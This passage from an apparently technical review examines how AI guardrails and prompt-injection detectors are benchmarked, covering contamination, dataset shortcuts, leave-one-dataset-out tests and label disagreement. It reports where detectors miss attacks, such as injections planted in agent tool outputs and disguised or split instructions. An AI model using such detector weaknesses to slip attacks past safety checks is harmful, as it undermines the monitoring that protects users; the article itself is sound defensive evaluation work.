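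A guardrail does well when its maker's policy happens to match the test's. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes the policy behind IBM's first Granite guardrail. Its examples of harmful prompts include mild questions, such as how to work out a phone's PIN, and the guardrail's training data covers social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Later versions of the guardrail came second and third on Young's new prompts, possibly because IBM's policy matches Young's labels, though nobody has tested this.

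Alibaba's policy may also explain part of Qwen3Guard-8B's lead on the public set. Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 are jailbreaks, and the policy has a category for any prompt that explicitly tries to override the model's instructions. A guardrail that checks only for harmful content could allow a jailbreak that sets up a role for the model but does not yet ask for anything harmful. Young's test also clearly measures something different from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of all harmful prompts in Young's test, yet the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it an F1 of 99.0% on HarmBench.

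Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Alibaba counts these prompts as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose one. Switching from strict to loose raises the 8B model's F1 from 68.9% to 82.8% on ToxicChat but lowers it from 91.4% to 76.0% on the Aegis dataset. Borderline professional questions might get this verdict. Young's description of the parser mentions safe and unsafe verdicts but not controversial ones, so some of the fall on new prompts could depend on how the parser handled them.

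### A detector that went from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even steeper fall in *GuardNet*. They work at Quickium Technology, a Brazilian company that makes the guardrail of the same name and is developing a security gateway. Their test resembles the two-set design, with 50 synthetic prompts written by a language model and the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless. protectai-v2, a widely used detector from the security company ProtectAI, had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on the synthetic prompts and 0.000 on the public ones. Here the synthetic set was the familiar-looking one, and the public benchmark served as new data.

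The collapse, which Neves and colleagues take as evidence of memorisation, could instead come from testing the detector on prompts it isn't meant to catch. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, while the prompts in JailbreakBench are plain requests, such as one for a guide to manipulating share prices. An injection detector should call all 200 "benign", and this one did so for all 100 harmful prompts and 99 of the 100 harmless ones. Fomin also found that it caught 0% of harmful requests. In support of memorisation, Neves and colleagues point out that the language model may have reproduced publicly known attacks, and say that JailbreakBench appeared after the detector's release.

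The other results are also consistent with the detector having been given the wrong task. Its AUC on JailbreakBench was 0.600, and two other detectors of injections and jailbreaks scored 0.650 and 0.574, all close to guessing. Two general-purpose language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.839 and 0.864. A general model may recognise a harmful request without being trained on attacks, whereas a detector that looks for attack wording has nothing to detect when the request contains none.

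The table's F1 of 0.000 is misleadingly low. Neves and colleagues describe the figures as the best F1 at any threshold, but this one must come from a fixed threshold. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, so the best F1 cannot be lower than that. GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.923 on the synthetic prompts, where the developers had tuned its threshold, to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, only slightly above the 0.667 from flagging everything.

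### Fifteen detectors on agents' data

Neither study can separate poor generalisation from a change of task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gets closer by keeping the task the same. Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank records, where an attacker may have planted an instruction.

Liu started with AgentDojo, a public simulation of agents at work, which includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each job. Running those calls without an attack gives outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted an attack in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Searching for the attack text is simpler but fails because AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines, so every output with one of the attacks would have counted as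 harmless.

The matched set uses three attack templates and has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. The shifted set uses five other templates on the same jobs and tools, with 720 injected and 975 harmless outputs. Liu also added τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks inside emails, tables and answers about code. For each detector and set, Liu reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ratio of injected to harmless outputs cannot affect this measure, but it slightly overstates every detector's performance because Liu set the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test.

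| Detector | AgentDojo, matched | AgentDojo, shifted | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

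New attack templates alone did little to lower the detectors' performance. All seven detectors in the table did slightly better on the shifted set than on the matched one, and the order hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the two sets' rankings of the fifteen detectors is about 0.85. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two of the five shifted templates are variants of one template in the matched set, so this was a mild test of new wording.

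The detectors' ranking changed much more when the data came from a new source. Kendall's tau is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, 0.31 between τ-bench and BIPIA, and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. With fifteen detectors, none of these differs significantly from zero. PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its AUC on AgentDojo is a fairly good 0.83, and its default threshold catches 73% of the attacks there, but it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. ProtectAI v2, the detector from the GuardNet study, does badly on all three sources. JailbreakBench was an unfair test of it, but its perfect score on 50 synthetic prompts also overstated how well it detects prompt injections.

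The detectors' rankings by false-alarm rate at default thresholds were more consistent, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on these two datasets. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

Liu then checked the training data of the two detectors whose makers had published enough of it. PIGuard's data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appears in PIGuard's data. Testing on that half alone lowers PIGuard's recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Its high score therefore does not depend on having seen the same attacks, but it had trained on attacks of the same kind, from the same source and in the same sort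 of document.

A second comparison tests whether having seen the attack text helps. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those with one of the nine it had not. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent simulations, had trained on attacks inside similar tool outputs. It had not seen the simulations' own attacks, at least not word for word. Liu concludes that the form of the training text matters more than the attacks in it. The evidence comes from two detectors, and searches for exact copies miss paraphrases. Still, a check for duplicate prompts would have found nothing wrong with PIGuard's score on the test half of BIPIA, and that score did not predict its 2.1% on AgentDojo.

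### When a ranking survives a fall in scores

Rankings can stay the same even when scores fall. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, which researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They took pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and gave human labellers the original instructions. Accuracy on the new pictures was 11 to 14 points lower, but the order of the classifiers stayed nearly the same. A classifier's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

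Recht and colleagues argued against overfitting to the old test, based on this pattern. Later classifiers had more opportunity to adapt to that test, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall further, but it fell less. The new pictures seemed to be slightly harder, and accuracy almost exactly matched the old results when the researchers kept only the easiest candidates. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the fall to a statistical bias in how the new set matched the quality of the old one. Correcting for it left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Young's new prompts were deliberately harder, but even a careful copy of a test set can turn out harder by accident.

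ImageNet's new test set was built from the same source and by the same procedure as the original, so it is more like Liu's shifted set, where the ranking also held, than like a different benchmark. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar pattern among 19 guardrails in eight domains. Guardrails that did well in one part of a domain, such as messaging within social media, tended to do well in its other parts, but different guardrails led in different domains.

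Comparisons of whole language models also suggest that a high score on one safety benchmark may not carry over to another. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports high rank correlations among most mathematics benchmarks, which all test much the same skill. Safety benchmarks seem to have less in common. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), four benchmarks ranked twelve models with a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means full agreement between rankings and 0 means none. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring methods and found that the top and bottom ranks were fairly stable, but one model in the middle moved by nine places. If guardrails behave like these models, a public ranking helps least when builders are choosing between guardrails with similar scores, as they often are.

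### Telling the explanations apart

Recht and colleagues divide a fall in score into three parts: adaptation to the old test, which includes training on it; differences between the two kinds of data; and chance in drawing the new sample. In Young's study, contamination belongs to the first part, while harder prompts and differences in class balance and labels belong to the second. One score on each dataset is not enough to tell how much of the fall comes from each of these two parts.

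Testers could check whether a guardrail's high score on public prompts carries over to new ones by rewriting a sample of those prompts, keeping each request and its style but changing the words. If the guardrail catches the originals and misses the rewrites, it has probably learned the wording. To make sure the rewrites are no harder to catch, raters who do not know which prompts are new should judge how harmful both versions are and how openly they state the harm. To measure the effect of disguise separately, testers could write plain and disguised versions of the same new requests. If the score dropped only on the disguised versions, that would suggest difficulty was the cause.

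Relabelling both sets under one policy would make their labels comparable, provided the tester drops the prompts on which the raters disagree. To account for class balance, the tester need only report recall and the false-positive rate separately, and measure the false-positive rate on more than 10 harmless prompts. Harmless prompts in the same professional style as the new attacks would also show whether a guardrail that catches those attacks can distinguish them from ordinary work.

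Prompts that appeared after a guardrail's release cannot be in its training data, so testing on them rules out direct contamination. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tests guardrails on six threats that surfaced while one of those guardrails was in use. Sangfor, the security company that sells that guardrail and employs some of the paper's authors, chose these threats because the guardrail had failed on them. A low score for an older version of it is therefore to be expected, and is weak evidence of how it handles new prompts in general. The test sets are a fairer test of other guardrails, but they still contain only threats that got past one product.

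The most direct evidence about contamination is the guardrail's training data, which lets a tester compare prompts the guardrail has seen with similar ones it has not. Few makers publish enough of this data to search. Of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough.

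## What a classifier learns from a dataset besides harm

Suppose a builder trains a guardrail on 1,000 unsafe prompts from a jailbreak forum and 1,000 safe ones from an archive of office emails. Every email begins with a subject line, and no forum post does. A rule that flags any text without a subject line classifies all 2,000 prompts correctly, as well as any prompts the builder held back from the same two sources. In use, the rule flags every ordinary chatbot question and allows every attack that arrives by email.

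The missing subject line is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no lasting link to harm. A classifier learns both shortcuts and real signs of harm, because both reduce errors on the training data. Shortcuts could explain why PIGuard did well on the unseen half of BIPIA but badly on AgentDojo.

### Earlier work on dataset bias

Computer vision researchers studied this problem before guardrails existed. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. The datasets covered different subjects, which made the task easier, but even with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One dataset had mostly side views, for example,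 and another had many racing cars.

These differences affected how well classifiers worked on other datasets. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures with cars. Average precision, which summarises precision and recall across thresholds, had a mean of 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. They suggested four causes: which pictures the makers selected, how photographers framed them, how labellers understood the categories, and which pictures represented everything that is not a car. The last cause applies directly to guardrails, because a dataset's safe prompts represent everything harmless.

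Larger and more varied datasets did not solve the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three collections of 12 million to a billion images each, mostly from the web. A modern neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing at random would get 33.3%. As a check, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then only memorise individual training pictures, which does not help with new ones.

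The way people write text examples can give away the label. Language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. For two large datasets, crowd workers received the first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the second sentences alone, which should have made the task impossible. The classifier labeled 67% of examples correctly in one dataset and about 53% in the other, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Workers often used words such as "nobody" in contradictions, and some of their other habits matched the example in their instructions.

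Three leading systems of the time scored 85–87% on the first dataset, but only 69–73% on the examples that the one-sentence classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples might not help. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

Abusive-language detection is closer to what guardrails do. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so dataset makers often search for topics that attract it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (*Detection of Abusive Language*, 2019) examined a popular Twitter dataset in which many of the sexist tweets were about female football commentators. They trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing the words "football" or "sport". The classifier flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were.

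The same classifier had an F1 of 80.5% on its own dataset and between 53% and 62% on five others. But the drop was small between two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, whose makers had sampled posts almost at random. A classifier trained on either one had an F1 of about 85% on the other, less than 4 points below a classifier trained on that other dataset. The size of the drop seems to depend a lot on how the makers collected the data.

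Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found another shortcut in the same Twitter dataset: two accounts had written 65% of its hateful tweets. They calculated that a classifier that only recognised those two accounts would have an F1 of 87%. Two published systems had reported scores above 90%. Those scores fell below 80% when Arango and colleagues corrected mistakes in how the developers had separated training and test data, and below 50% on a different Twitter dataset.

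Arango and colleagues then limited each account to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. On the different Twitter dataset, the two systems' F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 52% for one and 62% for the other, after training on half as many examples. Some of the improvement may have come from the added dataset rather than the wider spread of authors.

### How the leave-one-dataset-out test works

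In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a tester shuffles the prompts from all sources, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. Nearly every test prompt then comes from a source that also supplied training prompts. The leave-one-dataset-out test holds back whole datasets instead:

1. Choose K datasets, D₁ to D_K, and a metric M, such as accuracy.
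2. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ, and train a classifier, f₋ᵢ, on all the others.
3. Calculate the classifier's score on the dataset set aside: Sᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each dataset has been the test set once.

The tester can average the K scores or pool all the predictions and calculate one score. An average can hide a failure on one source. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own attack detector, gives both the mean F1 over the left-out datasets and the F1 for each one. The score on one dataset, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure, is far below the mean.

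Pooling is often necessary for AUC because a dataset with only safe or only unsafe prompts has no pairs of safe and unsafe prompts to compare. But a pooled AUC compares scores from K separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own test prompts well.

### Results on 18 datasets

For this test, Fomin drew on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret, along with ordinary prompts and emails. Two of them were the small and large versions of the same password game, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17.

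As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fomin recorded the activations at the end of the user's message (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and trained a logistic regression on them. Logistic regression gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers call a simple classifier trained on activations a probe.

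| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Stated gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random safe prompt scored higher than a random unsafe one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the stated gap. Fomin first published the Llama result in February 2026 and added the other three models in a later revision. For those three, Fomin chose the activation layer that did best in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so their gaps may be slightly too small.

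A classifier could score highly on this collection by recognising only which dataset each prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only unsafe prompts, and five contain only safe ones. Calculations from the published sizes and labels show that a classifier that recognised the source perfectly and ignored everything else would be right about 90% of the time if it gave every prompt the more common label in its dataset. If it used each dataset's share of unsafe prompts as the score, its AUC would be about 0.97. Cross-validation cannot show how much of the probe's 0.996 came from recognising sources.

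The next table shows the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe on each dataset at a threshold of 0.5. Six datasets also have an official test portion, which allows a comparison with new prompts from a known source. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Unsafe | Accuracy, known source | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 520 | 100% | – | 90.8% |
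| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool responses | 1,054 | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | – | 63.1% |
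| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, mostly role-play | 2,210 | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 10,000 | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 5,000 | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Injections and biased requests | 546 | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks that manipulate context | 8,236 | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | – | 92.4% |
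| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| Enron | Office emails | 10,000 | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-writing examples | 1,001 | 0% | – | 95.1% |

The difference between the two columns ranges from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on Jayavibhav. The kind of attack does not explain the range of scores. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probe caught more than twice as large a share of them in AdvBench as in HarmBench. On BIPIA, the probe classified 63% of the prompts correctly, while flagging every prompt would have been correct for 95%.

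The Enron result resembles the invented example in reverse. The probe mistakenly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data probably came from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly all contain an attack, so the probe may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of danger.

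Even a high score on a dataset left out of training can mislead. The probe flagged 98.9% of the conversations in InjecAgent, where a tool returns text containing an injection. But InjecAgent has no safe conversations, so the probe may have detected the injections or may flag any conversation with a tool call. The same method caught none of these attacks when Fomin used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

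Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and a builder could not have known it in advance. Ranking quality also varied, with AUC on individual mixed datasets ranging from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

The gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test persists without single-label datasets, which make shortcuts easy. Fomin repeated the comparison on the five datasets with a real mixture of safe and unsafe prompts, excluding BIPIA because 95% of it is unsafe, and found a gap of 12.5 points of accuracy, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. Knowing which of these five datasets a prompt came from does not reveal its label, so the gap needs another explanation. The classifier may have learned signs of harm that hold only within one dataset, or the datasets' makers may have labelled similar prompts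 differently.

### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin also tried to identify the shortcuts. Individual activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, and on average 47 are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

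Fomin trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out each dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset i left out, the retention score is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. When datasets are left out one at a time, the weight stays above 1.8 in most cases but drops to 0.2 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention score is then 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, which means most of its weight comes from that dataset. A negative score means the weight changed sign, so the feature went from indicating danger to indicating safety, or the reverse.

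Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention score was 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama features were active about as often on safe prompts as on unsafe ones. The other six were active mostly on unsafe prompts, so they would have passed a simple check for features linked to attacks. But one of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

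A low retention score shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but not that it is unrelated to harm. Mosscap, which accounts for six of the shortcut features, supplies almost all the password-extraction prompts in the collection. A feature that detects requests for a secret password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, yet it could be a sound way to recognise such attacks. Every Mosscap prompt also includes the same system prompt with the same password. A feature that recognises that text would also get a low retention score, but it would be a true shortcut.

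Fomin also trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source, much as Torralba and Efros had done with pictures. It was correct for 96.6% of prompts when using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% when using the original activations, against a baseline of 5.6%. A probe could therefore exploit a prompt's source, but this does not prove that it does. Some differences between sources are also legitimate, since a good guardrail should be able to tell an office email from an attempt to extract a password.

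### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

If the identified shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should raise the score on left-out datasets. Fomin removed the 14 Llama features, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. The score rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information and replace the removed ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

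None of seven standard remedies helped much either. Fomin tried six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide the source from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
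| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance safe and unsafe prompts | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

For comparison, accuracy on the six datasets with an official test portion averaged 14 points lower when the source was left out. Although the overall changes were small, removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

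That experiment gives the most evidence about the cause. A direction is a particular combination of activations. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the source also help to recognise attacks. Those directions held 9.2% of the probe's weight, against 0.4% expected by chance. The probe may use the source as a shortcut, or the sources may contain different attacks, with some of the same signs revealing both the source and an attack. Fomin considers the overlap consistent with entanglement but not proof of it.

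A more direct way to test for shortcuts is to change the harm in a prompt and keep everything else the same. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) did this with probes on several language models. It trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, as in the invented example. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen collections. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, mostly scoring above 95%.

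Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the unsafe prompts with harmless ones, keeping the length and grammar. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the new prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical form of the attack prompts, the probes allowed 83–100%. The sentence form therefore caused most of the false alarms, though some prompts may have sounded odd after the word changes, and the rewording may have made the text more like the harmless dataset in other ways.

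When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether the original prompts were harmful, the models were right for 96–100% of them. The models could recognise the harm, but the probes had learned something easier. These results show that shortcuts can cause failures when all the examples with a given label come from one source. Fomin trained probes on 16 datasets at a time, including several with both labels, so shortcuts may account for a smaller part of their errors.

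### Leaving out whole kinds of attack

The training data may still contain a dataset similar to the one left out. When Fomin left out AdvBench, for example, the training data still included HarmBench, which also contains harmful requests. A leave-one-category-out test removes every dataset in a category at once, so the classifier is tested on a kind of attack that the remaining categories don't contain.

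| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in outside text (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Safe prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only harmful requests became much harder to detect. AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so training on either one had helped the probe recognise the other. Training on one jailbreak dataset apparently did little to help it recognise the other. Detection of LLMail improved by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also left out of training. The first column differs by up to about five points from averages of the earlier per-dataset results, so the differences of a point or less mean little.

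A classifier that has learned no shortcut can still fail on a new kind of attack because its training never covered that kind. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) presents a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts built to limit two common shortcuts. Harmful and harmless instructions both appear inside and after a quoted document, and harmless prompts also contain words such as "ignore" and "override". A rule based only on the instruction's position was right for 54.4% of the prompts with a quoted document.

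On a random split of the training data, Akhi's classifier classified every test prompt correctly. But the prompts came from templates, and 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then left three types of attack out of training: disguised text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt. The classifier still caught every injection of the two main types it had trained on, but only 18.2% of the disguised injections.

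Adding 24 examples of disguised and split instructions to the training data raised accuracy on a related test subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. Changing the size of the training set or the model had no comparable effect. Most of these failures therefore seem to have happened because the training data lacked such examples, not because the classifier lacked capacity. Real attacks vary more than prompts from a few templates, so 24 examples would probably help less outside this dataset.

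### What the gap means for a builder

The size of the gap depends on which datasets the tester includes. Datasets like SafeGuard would have shown almost no gap, while datasets like Jayavibhav would have shown a very large one. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem if the datasets share a method of collection, and that it can err in either direction if the datasets do not resemble the prompts in use. An audit of Fomin's datasets also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them safe, so the safe datasets were not entirely new to the probes.

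Conflicting labels may also explain part of the gap. A leave-one-dataset-out test on relabelled sources would reduce this problem. GuardZoo, the benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, contains such sources.

The test also evaluates a training method, since it produces a new classifier for each left-out dataset. A large gap for Fomin's probes does not show that a particular commercial guardrail has an equally large one. A test of finished detectors, like Liu's, more closely matches the choice a buyer faces.

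The leave-one-dataset-out test trains the classifier on no prompts from the source it is tested on, but builders can usually add some prompts from their own product to the training data. The test's score is therefore too low for a builder who can collect and label such prompts. The score on a source already in the training data is too high, unless the builder has as many labeled prompts as the dataset's makers had. On Jayavibhav, the first score was 69.1% and the second was 94.5%. Fomin did not measure how quickly accuracy rises from one to the other as a classifier trains on its first 50 or 500 prompts from a new source.

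The added prompts should include both safe and unsafe ones. If a builder adds 500 harmless customer questions but takes all the unsafe prompts from a public jailbreak collection, the classifier can learn a new shortcut and allow anything that sounds like a customer, including a customer's harmful request.

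## How sources, labels and class balance shape the score

Whoever builds a test set decides where the prompts come from, what counts as unsafe and how many prompts of each kind to include. Each decision can greatly change the same guardrail's score. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guardrails in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* and ranked Qwen3Guard-4B first by recall. It would have ranked tenth if they had counted its "controversial" verdict as safe instead of unsafe.

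### How often labellers disagree

GuardZoo, a benchmark released in May 2026, contains 32,460 samples from nine public datasets. Its developers relabelled every sample, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* describes. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each decided whether a sample was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated. All three gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 samples (62%). Human annotators settled the other 12,327 (38%).

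The 38% overstates how often the models disagreed about harm. Two models that both called a prompt unsafe still counted as disagreeing if one chose only hate speech and the other chose hate speech and misinformation, and 35% of the unsafe samples ended up in more than one category. But the developers accepted unanimous labels without sending them to the human annotators, so any mistake all three models shared is still in the benchmark.

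Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *FlexGuard*, which introduces their own guardrail and a benchmark called FlexBench. Some of them work at ByteDance. A language model proposed a category and one of five severity levels for each prompt, and trained annotators then checked the proposals. The model and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts. The annotators could see the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree.

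Agreement can be much higher when labellers apply a known policy and only have to choose between two labels. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public datasets and kept their original labels. Two language models relabelled 150 items, each under its source dataset's policy, without access to the original labels. Their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87 (kappa). This suggests that much of the conflict between datasets comes from their different rules more than from careless labelling. But Hu checked only 25 items from each of six datasets, and the models may have been trained on some of these public datasets.

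A guardrail's maker can also attribute the guardrail's mistakes to wrong labels. Astroware AI did this in its technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). It reviewed 1,420 of its guardrail's failures on English benchmarks against its own written policy and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%). These cases made up 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. The company reported that correcting these labels lowered the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

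Some of the corrections are easy to accept, since the benchmark had labelled a request for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful. But the company reviewed only failures, so its corrections could only raise the score. If the guardrail had flagged another harmless joke that the benchmark also labelled harmful, this would have counted as a correct catch and nobody would have reviewed it, even though it would be a false alarm under the company's policy. A company policy more permissive than the benchmark's could also explain the contrast between 77% and 3%. A fair correction would relabel a random sample of all the prompts, including those the guardrail got right.

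### When the guardrail's policy does not match the dataset's

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard's F1 is 89.4% on the Aegis dataset but 72.1% on OpenAI Moderation, a more permissive dataset on which it flags too much.

Switching Qwen3Guard between its strict and loose modes isolates the effect of policy, because the prompts, labels and model stay the same. In Alibaba's test, loose mode scores higher on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode scores higher on the other five English prompt datasets. On OpenAI Moderation, switching the 8B model from strict to loose raises its F1 from 68.8% to 81.3%. The software company ServiceNow found the same pattern when it tested the model for *AprielGuard*, the paper on its own guardrail. The switch raised F1 from 63% to 81% on ToxicChat and lowered it from 92% to 76% on Aegis.

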